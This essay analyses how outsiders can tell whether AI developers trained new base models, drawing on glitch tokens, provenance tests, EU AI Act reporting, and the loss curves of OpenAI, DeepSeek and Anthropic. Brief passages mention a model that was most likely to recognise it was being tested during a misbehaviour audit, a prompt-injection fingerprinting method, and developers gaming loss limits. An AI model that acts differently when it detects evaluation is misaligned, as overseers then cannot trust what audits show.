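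Researchers looked for glitch tokens in seven models, which used three tokenizers between them. They asked each model to repeat every entry in its vocabulary, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They classed an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895 in all.

Two models with the same tokenizer should have different glitch tokens if their developers trained them on different text, because different tokens will have been rare. A commentator can therefore compare the sets to judge whether two models share a base. Li and colleagues were studying reliability, not ancestry, but they reported how much the sets overlapped:

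| Models with the same tokenizer | Shared glitch tokens | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 1,827 | 65% |
| Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B | 955 | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | 1,070 | 34% |

These figures suggest that overlap alone is not reliable evidence of ancestry. The two Llama 2 models learned from the same data but had the smallest percentage overlap, so a difference in size can change the set by itself. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo separately, yet they overlapped more than Llama 2 13B did with Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama model.

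Part of the problem is that the tests also catch ordinary mistakes. A model may understand a word and still miscount its letters, and better post-training could correct that without a new base. A forecaster would do better to compare models of similar size and use only the repetition task. The wrong answers may also help, because two models that replace the same rare token with the same unrelated word are more likely to share a base. An untrained token's numbers depend on the random values at the start of the training run.

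Testing every token is laborious. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so running three tasks five times on each, as Li and colleagues did, would take 1.5 million requests. Their faster method reads the numbers inside the network, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Outsiders could instead test only the tokens that caused trouble in the previous model.

If the size and tokenizer are unchanged, a large change in the set is moderate evidence of a new base, though continued pretraining can also change the set if the new text contains the rare tokens. A close match suggests the same base, but a new run on nearly the same text could also produce one.

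### Other tests of ancestry

More recent tests of ancestry are more precise but require information that outsiders rarely have. They are mainly meant to help a model's owner find out whether someone else has copied it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test of whether a model derives from a given base or was trained independently from scratch, which is almost the same question a forecaster has. But the test generally assumes full access to the base model.

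*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model descends from a particular training run. Models remember later training data better than earlier data, so a model whose text shows traces of that run's data order probably descends from it. The tester needs the run's training examples in order, which no frontier developer publishes.

*Stemma* (2026) needs only ordinary text answers from the model being tested, but also needs next-token scores from the possible ancestor. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) adds statistical guarantees to this kind of analysis. Such tests could reveal that a product uses an open-weight base. They are much less useful to outsiders comparing two closed OpenAI models, although OpenAI or an auditor with access could run them.

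Outsiders can sometimes test whether two models started from the same weights, using a method from research on "subliminal learning". Researchers give one model a preference, such as a favourite animal, and have it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on those numbers. The second model tends to pick up the preference if both models started from the same weights. This happened between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI reportedly built from the same initial weights. The test requires the developer to let customers fine-tune both models, and shared initial weights don't strictly prove a shared pretraining run.

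### The developer's own account

A detailed account from the developer is the best evidence outsiders can get. A technical report like Microsoft AI's can disclose that training started from random weights, what data it used and how long it ran, while published log-perplexities can show whether the base model improved. But many developers publish much less, and short descriptions are easy to misread. When GPT-5.2 came out, a Microsoft blog post said it had a "new architecture". Taken literally, this implies a new base model, but companies also use "architecture" loosely to describe a whole product.

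The account can also come long after the release, so it is more useful for checking the other signs, as with OpenAI's models since GPT-4o, than for predicting the next run.

### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report some training runs to the European Commission, possibly before the runs begin. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should estimate this total before starting a large pretraining run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most.

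Under the guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its large pretraining run, and anything the same developer later does to it counts as part of the same model. An update made by continued pretraining or new post-training therefore shouldn't count as a new model, whatever its version number. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. The listed contents don't include a start date, but the Commission could infer the approximate date from a notice filed on time.

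The threshold is low enough to cover most frontier runs, even a run one fiftieth the size of Grok 4's, but Microsoft AI's pretraining run for MAI-Base-1 would fall below it. The European Commission was reviewing the threshold in 2026, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and it is less clear how the law applies to models a company never sells. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume such models are exempt.

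Outsiders don't see the notices. *Article 52*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but doesn't require the list to include training dates. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission wouldn't comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

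Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests that month. The Commission may learn more about new training runs through stricter enforcement without forecasters learning anything.

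Developers must publish a summary of each model's training content. If two releases share a summary, the developer may be treating them as one model under the Commission's definition, whereas a separate summary would suggest a new base model. In March 2026, an EU official said that larger developers had been reluctant to provide these summaries (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). By early August, AIAL had counted 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The duty applies when a developer puts a model on the EU market, so even a complete summary normally appears only after the pretraining run has ended.

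## OpenAI's base models from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's models offer the best test of these signs. Outsiders argued through 2025 and much of 2026 about which of its products had a new base model. In November 2026 the company published log-perplexities that settle some of those arguments. Others remain open because a base model's loss shows how well it predicts text but not where its weights came from.

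### The sequence of releases

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, followed by the reasoning model o1, GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reasoning model o3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 in early 2026, GPT-5.5 (the rumoured "Spud") that spring, and GPT-6 Astra by October. GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest model by 17 November, when the blogger Willison (2026) wrote that it had met a mixed reception and scored slightly below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

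OpenAI disclosed little about how it made most of these models, so outsiders filled the gaps:

| Model | What OpenAI said | What outsiders inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One new model trained on text, images and sound | A new base model |
| GPT-4.5 | Its largest model so far, from scaling up pretraining | A new and much larger base |
| GPT-5 | Little about the base | More training on GPT-4o's base |
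| GPT-5.2 | Little about the base | Disputed |
| GPT-5.5 | Two years of research coming together | The first full retrain since GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Years of work on pretraining and later stages | A larger run than GPT-4.5's |

According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the statement about GPT-5.5. The statement about GPT-6 comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which credits long efforts in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Both statements are consistent with a new base model, but neither gives a start date or specifies that training began from random weights.

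In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 had used less. OpenAI has since published losses but not compute, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast properly.

### SemiAnalysis's claim

The best-known claim about OpenAI's pretraining comes from a November 2025 article about Google's chips by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis wrote that no successful full-scale pretraining run at OpenAI since GPT-4o had led to a new frontier model that was "broadly deployed".

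OpenAI had pretrained GPT-4.5 and released small open-weight models such as gpt-oss-20b since May 2024, so some readers were wrong to take this claim to mean that it had pretrained nothing in that time. GPT-4.5 would contradict the claim if it were not limited to "broadly deployed" models. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, according to the reference page *GPT 4.5*. It offered the model as a research preview and withdrew it from its API in July 2025.

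GPT-4.5 also took serious engineering work. The same page quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, saying the company couldn't have trained it on precisely the same stack as GPT-4. So OpenAI could complete a very large run in this period, but it lacked a large new base model that it could afford to serve to most of its customers.

SemiAnalysis went further in early January 2026, stating in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) that OpenAI had used GPT-4o's base for all its recent flagship models, including o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. This claim is about shared weights, so it is much harder to check from outside OpenAI.

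Commentators found some evidence by plotting how accurately the models answered questions about events in different months. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 seemed to have learned about the first half of 2024 through mid-training, which suggests that all three used an older base. GPT-5.2 could answer questions about later events, but its accuracy dipped sharply for events between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

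The dip could mean that OpenAI had added the newer data late, that training on it had gone wrong, or that the model had learned it but failed to use it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, sometimes responded that it couldn't be 2026 and treated anything set in that year as fiction. The plots were therefore reasonable evidence about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but not about GPT-5.2.

SemiAnalysis's original claim may have been nearly out of date when the firm published it. Outsiders later concluded that reinforcement learning on Spud was under way by 11 March 2026. If they were right and pretraining took three to four months, it must have started by about mid-December 2025, and it may well have started before the article appeared. That date assumes Spud had a new base, which is likely but not certain. Still, a report that a company has struggled with pretraining is weak evidence about whether it is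 trying again.

### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Publishing the results gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a shared measure for safety standards.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.876, while the most recent models are below 0.8. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of 37% on average (geometric mean). A log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to 40%, and 0.8 to 45%.

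These small differences in prediction have accompanied large differences in usefulness. Raschka finds it striking how well the measure still tracks what people see when they use the models. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't predict which ones.

The figures support much of what outsiders had inferred. o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o to three decimal places, and o3 is within 0.002 of it, as expected if all three share a base. The loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so OpenAI went almost three years without giving its main products a base model that predicted this code much better. GPT-4.5 was the exception, which was consistent with SemiAnalysis's wording.

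The figures are less helpful for GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz notes that its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's, which does not settle whether the two models share a pretraining run.

### Why equal loss doesn't prove shared weights

Log-perplexity is an average over many tokens, so two models can have the same log-perplexity but make different errors. On a test with two tokens, for example, one model might give the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, while another gives them 1 and 1/8. Both models would have a log-perplexity of 1.04, although all of the second model's error comes from one token.

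On a long test, the losses of two separate training runs are unlikely to match to many decimal places by chance. But they can easily be close, because runs that use similar data and similar amounts of effective compute should get similar losses. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o almost certainly came from different runs, yet their losses differ by less than 0.01.

Two models can share a base and still differ in loss, because continued pretraining lowers the loss, especially if the new data resembles the test, without replacing the weights. o3's slightly lower loss could be due to some extra training of GPT-4o's base.

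OpenAI could settle these cases by publishing each model's error on each token instead of the average. Two models with the same base should do unusually well or badly on the same tokens, even after some further training. Models trained separately would also show this pattern to some extent, because hard passages are hard for every model, so a comparison with a model known to be unrelated would help.

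### The puzzle of GPT-5.3

Press reports called GPT-5.5 the first full retrain since GPT-4.5, but Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's figures that pretraining began to improve earlier, with GPT-5.3. If no model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had a new base, GPT-5.3 shouldn't have been much better than GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.3's improvement over GPT-5.2 was probably small. GPT-5.2's loss was near 0.90 and GPT-5.5's was near 0.88, so if GPT-5.3 fell between them, it improved by less than about 0.03. Continued pretraining could plausibly improve an existing base by that much. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code, so adding more code to the training mixture would lower the loss even if the model got no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code as an unglamorous choice that may still produce gains.

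The press may also have meant a full-scale retrain. OpenAI could have trained a smaller base from scratch for GPT-5.3 and a larger one for GPT-5.5, and reporters would have noticed the larger project. In late 2025, press reports and rumours linked two other code names, Shallotpeat and Garlic, to OpenAI's work on new base models, so there was more than one project that could have produced GPT-5.3's base.

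Another possibility is that OpenAI derived GPT-5.3 from Spud before Spud was ready, either by distilling a smaller model from Spud's base or by building on weights saved partway through the run. The dates allow this, because Spud's pretraining was probably complete by early March and a good intermediate version could have existed weeks earlier. There is no direct evidence for it, though.

Continued pretraining is the simplest of these explanations, because it requires no unreported training run and agrees with the press reports. A new small base model is almost as plausible. A reasonable probability that GPT-5.3 counts as a model trained from scratch is therefore below one half, but not low.

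### METR's analysis

For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, although its loss is lower still.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the chart as showing remarkable acceleration over about a year. An ordinary scaling law predicts that the curve would instead flatten if effective compute grew steadily.

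The slow rate before 2026 is an average of a rapid fall and a long period with little change. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT ran on at launch, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later. It then barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The early fall was steeper than anything on METR's second line, so the loss had already fallen rapidly over a few months before 2026. OpenAI's release of several successively better base models within a year is new.

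The apparent acceleration could have several causes. OpenAI may have trained much larger models, found better methods, or improved its data. AI systems may be helping its researchers find improvements faster, in which case the acceleration might continue or increase. The measurement may also exaggerate the change. All of these could be true at once, and the chart can't be used to distinguish them because it contains no information about compute.

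### gw's reply

gw argues that METR's report should have included a more ordinary explanation, and calls it the null hypothesis that others have to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once in Spud. After that, it used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime to train progressively larger models.

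The dates fit this account. Brockman made his remark about two years of research near the date of the breakpoint on METR's chart. gw also guesses that an OpenAI model which solved a well-known mathematics problem was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same base. If so, that base would have existed by about August or September 2026, two months or more before GPT-6.2's release. The gap between Spud and this base would then be about five or six months, enough time for a training run of three to four months or for a few overlapping runs.

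Prices are also consistent with better methods having made a strong base model affordable for the first time. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-4.5's loss but cost a fifth as much per output token, though newer servers account for some of that difference. Spud's lower cost makes it a larger advance than its loss alone suggests.

But most of the recent fall in loss came after Spud. If the loss was about 0.90 in February 2026 and followed METR's line for nine months, it reached about 0.78 with GPT-6.2. Only about 0.02 of that fall had happened by GPT-5.5, and the remaining 0.10 came over the next seven months or so. Brockman's two years of research can't explain this later fall unless OpenAI held some of that research back, so gw's account has to attribute it to larger runs.

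The scaling law L = A·C^(−α) + E gives a rough idea of how much larger. C is now effective compute, and OpenAI has not published α or E, so the table shows what a fall from 0.876 to 0.78 would require under different assumptions:

| α | E = 0 | E = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10x | 90x |
| 0.1 | 3x | 10x |

At the long-run rates of 5x a year for training compute and 3x for algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows about fivefold in seven months. Normal growth therefore explains the lowest figure in the table, and the 10x figures are only twice as high. A backlog of unused compute could easily account for the difference, since the electrical capacity behind OpenAI's compute rose more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 while the loss of its main models stayed flat. Only the 90x figure would be hard to explain without large new improvements in method, and even that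 is less than the 114x that the long-run rates would give over the 21 months since GPT-4.5.

So OpenAI's losses are compatible with no increase in the underlying pace of research. gw's account is a good default because it needs only delayed progress, the same mechanism that makes a restart release a backlog of improvements. But the account isn't established, and gw doesn't claim that it is definitely true. It depends on a remark by an executive with reasons to praise the product, and on a general belief that OpenAI's earlier runs had failed. It also doesn't rule out help from AI systems, which could have contributed to both the repair of OpenAI's pretraining and the later runs.

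### Problems with the measurement

A change of tokenizer can distort the series. Log-perplexity is averaged per token, and a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces lowers it by making each piece easier to predict. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises this problem for comparisons between companies, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI and therefore gets lower values. Mowshowitz mentions a similar concern within one company, that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o.

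If it didn't, the apparent plateau may be partly due to the new tokenizer. If that tokenizer encodes the test code in 3% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 per GPT-4 token. That would be a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91, about as large as the later improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

A tokenizer change could also exaggerate the recent fall, but the new tokenizer would have to produce about 15% more tokens from the same code to explain the whole fall from 0.90 to 0.78. Outsiders can test this by sending identical text to GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and comparing the billed token counts. Equal counts would rule out a tokenizer effect for this period.

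The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but doesn't dismiss the possibility. Random error alone is unlikely to be the cause. If the errors on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.8 and the test has the equivalent of 100,000 independent tokens, the standard error of a model's loss is

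1.8/√100,000 ≈ 0.006

Differences between models are more precise than that, because all the models are tested on the same hard passages. Noise of this size could explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and make the step at GPT-5.3 less clear, but it could not produce a fall of 0.12.

A small, narrow test can also be systematically biased. OpenAI's codebase has its own libraries and conventions, so a model trained on more code like it will predict the test better without becoming better in general. If OpenAI's recent models wrote some of the test code, newer models trained on similar output would have a further advantage. The test would then show faster progress than one based on books or scientific papers.

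Larsen and colleagues add that developers can manipulate perplexity. They say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its ability. Manipulation matters little for perplexity figures measured before anyone proposed limits on them, but it will matter more for future figures if OpenAI and its competitors adopt Pachocki's proposal.

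Another weakness is that METR dated the models by release, and the gap between pretraining and release varies from model to model. If GPT-6.2's base was ready in August and OpenAI released it in November, while GPT-5.5's gap was only two months, the real fall was steeper than the chart implies. If GPT-5.5 had the longer gap, the fall was shallower. Some of the models also share a base, so the chart has fewer independent training runs than points.

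### Data that would decide between the explanations

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would be the most useful addition. If the recent models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, larger training runs explain the fall in loss. If they lie well below that curve, better methods or data must explain part of the fall.

Better methods could still be old ones that OpenAI had been slow to use, so the company would also have to disclose when its researchers made the main discoveries. The rival accounts differ on these points:

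| Data | If OpenAI released a backlog | If research itself sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for each base | Larger runs explain most of the later fall | Loss fell faster than larger runs can explain |
| Dates of the main discoveries | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | Mostly 2026 |
| Loss of the next base models | The fall slows as the backlog runs out | The fall continues or steepens |

OpenAI could address the measurement problems without revealing its methods by reporting error per byte instead of per token, and by adding test sets of ordinary prose and of code from other organisations. A list of which models began from random weights would resolve the question about GPT-5.3, and would probably reveal less to competitors than the losses it has already published. Kaplan, who responded with Anthropic's own curve, notes that researchers use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after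 pretraining, so OpenAI probably has recorded predictions for each run. Comparing those predictions with the results would show which improvements surprised its staff.

Without such disclosures, outsiders will have to wait for the next base models. At METR's recent rate, the loss would fall from about 0.78 in November 2026 to 0.70 by around May 2027. At the rate before 2026, it would take until the middle of 2030. Reaching 0.70 near the earlier date would count against gw's account, though not decisively, because nobody knows how large the backlog was. A slowdown would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI might choose to slow down before it runs out of improvements. Pachocki has proposed that developers stop at agreed levels of loss until they can monitor their models better.

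## How other developers have chosen

Outsiders have to guess which OpenAI models share weights, but some developers publish that information. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its models' weights along with reports on how it trained them, so we can follow one base model from its first pretraining run to its replacement.

### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips just under two months. According to the company's reports and model cards, all its flagship models in 2025 descended from those weights:

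| Model | Date | Starting weights | Pretraining tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Random | 14.8 trillion |
| R1 | January 2025 | V3 base | None |
| V3-0324 and R1-0528 | March and May 2025 | V3 base | None |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | V3 base | 0.84 trillion |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | V3.1 | 0.95 trillion |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | V3.2-Exp | None reported |
| V4-Pro | June 2026 (paper) | Random (inferred) | 33 trillion |

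DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the V3 base through post-training alone. In the 2025 *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported that this took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the time it had spent pretraining V3. The updates in March and May also kept the V3 base and improved only the post-training. For V3.1, DeepSeek trained the base further on longer passages.

V3.2-Exp is the most surprising step because DeepSeek gave a new form of attention to a model it had already trained. It added a small component, called an indexer, that scores all earlier tokens and passes only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones to the main attention layers. DeepSeek first froze the rest of the network and trained the indexer for about 2 billion tokens to imitate the model's existing attention. It then trained the whole model for another 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on. This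 worked partly because the old attention matrices kept their size and the indexer only selected which tokens they were applied to.

Together, the two rounds of continued pretraining used 12% as many tokens as V3's original run. DeepSeek therefore kept one base model competitive for a year with little additional pretraining. In its V3.2 report, however, the company acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models. It attributed this to using less training compute and said it planned to scale up pretraining. In December 2025, that was a fairly clear warning of a new run, but DeepSeek gave no date.

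*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the next model, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as many tokens as V3. Its new attention design merges the stored entries for neighbouring tokens before selecting among them, and some layers compress the entries much more heavily. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and a tenth as much memory for earlier tokens. DeepSeek also widened the channel that carries information between layers and adopted Muon, an optimizer that makes training converge faster.

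DeepSeek might have been able to add some of these changes to the old model one at a time, as it did with the indexer. But V3's weights would fill less than half of the new network, and they were trained with a different optimizer. Training from scratch is by far the most likely explanation for a network this different and a training set this large.

By the 6ND rule, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and V4-Pro about 9.7 × 10²⁴, so compute tripled in roughly 18 months. This growth of about 2x a year is far below the 5x trend for the largest runs. DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens. In the company's own tests, the V4-Flash base model beat the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks with about two thirds of its total pretraining compute. If benchmark scores are a fair guide, DeepSeek's methods had become at least 1.5 times as efficient.

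DeepSeek's choice to restart also gives an upper limit on the share of its progress that the old base could have used. If DeepSeek started V4 a year after V3, with methods three times as efficient and three times the compute, the product Pc was 9. Under the break-even rule, a restart then makes sense only if this transferable share is below about 0.89. The limit is loose because it assumes that DeepSeek judged correctly and that its methods improved at the usual rate.

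### Kimi K2 and K2.5

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, faced a similar decision in the same period and kept its old weights. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 Thinking followed in November with new post-training. For K2.5, released in January 2026, Moonshot trained the K2 base on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.

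Moonshot therefore used roughly as much compute on the update as on the original run, enough to have trained a new model of the same size. The break-even rule suggests it was right to update instead. Six months of progress at 3x a year makes methods 1.7 times as efficient, so with a budget equal to the old one, a restart would have been better only if the transferable share were below 0.42. DeepSeek waited longer and had three times its old budget, so the same rule favoured a new base.

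K2.5 also shows that a large token count doesn't always mean a model was trained from scratch. Its reported 15 trillion new tokens would mean a run from scratch for most developers.

By September 2026 Moonshot had also produced Kimi K3, which Magic estimated to be 2.5 times as efficient as K2. A gain that large probably required a new base model, but an efficiency estimate can't establish where the weights came from.

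### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic doesn't publish its models' ancestry, so its choices are harder to trace. In December 2026, Kaplan published the pretraining loss of its models since Claude 1, in response to OpenAI's release of similar data. 机器之心 reports these values from the charts:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
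| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss values can't be compared with OpenAI's, because GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 was measured on OpenAI's own code and with a different tokenizer. The change in how fast loss fell is more useful. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. The later rate is 2.4 times as fast, compared with METR's estimate of seven times for OpenAI. Even 2.4 may be too high, since Anthropic dated its newest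 models before any release.

Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that a developer subject to a limit on loss could make its models look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Because lowering the learning rate reduces loss without a new run, a drop on the chart can also be mistaken for a new base model.

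Kaplan also gives a safety reason for preferring stronger base models to more reinforcement learning. Anthropic put four models of increasing size through the same round of post-training, and an automated audit found less misbehaviour in the larger ones. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. If the pattern holds, comparisons of compute leave out a reason to train a larger base model.

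### When Claude's base models changed

The three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 probably share a base, and Mythos Preview and Fable 5, both at 0.250, probably do too. A commenter replying to Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, took the chart as confirmation that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from one pretraining run. Separate runs can have equal losses, so the chart doesn't confirm this, but a shared run is the natural reading for models released a few months apart.

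Anthropic must have trained at least one new base model between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, because Mythos is in a larger class than Sonnet and developers rarely enlarge a trained network. The table doesn't show how many others Anthropic trained in those 14 months.

The rest is mostly guesswork. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that new pretraining methods increased Opus 5.5's effective compute by about 3x. Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5.1 even though Opus is the smaller class, which is fairly good evidence of a new run or of heavy distillation from a larger model. Nesov also thinks the earlier Opus 5 may have been a less trained version of the same base.

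Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining. By a rough scaling-law estimate, lowering the loss from 0.250 to 0.237 takes 1.7 to 2.9 times as much effective compute, assuming a scaling exponent α between 0.05 and 0.1 and no irreducible loss. Moonshot doubled K2's training, so an extension of that size is plausible, but a new base model would explain the lower loss equally well. The August internal model's loss is within 0.001 of Fable 5.2's, so it may be an earlier version of the same model.

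dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried a different approach, using METR's chart of capability scores for public and unnamed internal Anthropic models. Two internal models had the same dates as public ones and scored within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay concluded that each pair came from one pretrained model. At the usual rate of progress, 1.7 points is about three weeks' difference. Matching dates are weak evidence, though, because a company can finish work on two unrelated models at the same time.

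Outsiders have been wrong about Anthropic's models before. Nesov estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov cut the estimate of their active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion and halved the estimate of their compute, measured in chips.

That disclosure also suggests that Anthropic has enough compute for the final run of a model trained from scratch. At 40% of nominal speed, a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s, less than 3% of what Epoch AI estimates the company had at the end of 2025. Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so fast that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

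### A run announced in advance

Anthropic has since given an approximate start date for a future run, which developers very rarely do. In late November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as one of the steps it was taking to slow its own development. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

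*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) goes further in its title than in the passage it quotes. Amodei described a delay to one model, which doesn't rule out further pretraining of existing ones. The passage also doesn't specify that the delayed model would start from random weights, although "the next generation of models" strongly suggests a new base. Nesov expects the new model to be larger than Fable and to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though this is also a guess.

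The break-even rule considers only compute and efficiency, so it doesn't account for a delay for safety reasons. But Anthropic needn't lose the full six weeks of progress. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, the recipe improves by about 14% in six weeks, and the delayed run can use the improved recipe from the start.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has given less detail about timing but was unusually clear about Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025. It stated in the model card that the model was not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited the model to better pretraining and post-training and said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen.

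Although Gemini 3 Pro was trained from scratch, Google lists the same knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for it and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An unchanged cutoff is normally evidence against a new training run, but in this case it would have been misleading.

Google DeepMind has explained its progress with Gemini 4 but hasn't described the training run. Its internal capability index had been rising steadily, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company credited more compute and organizational investment rather than a faster pace of AI-driven research. Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu later called AI systems that help build their successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November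 2026).

The two explanations may be compatible, since AI systems could have become more useful between the two statements or over a longer period than the index covers. Neither explanation includes a training compute figure. "More compute" is ambiguous, because Google DeepMind could have spent it on pretraining, reinforcement learning or experiments. A model with a new first digit in its name and an unusually high score probably has a new base, but the name and score are much weaker evidence than the model card for Gemini 3.

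### Why Microsoft trained without a teacher

Microsoft AI faced a different decision with MAI-Thinking-1, which was whether to train it on the outputs of a stronger model. That would have been quicker, but Microsoft AI chose not to because it believes a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them. It argues that intelligence gained by imitation lacks the steerability and robustness a model needs for long reinforcement learning runs.

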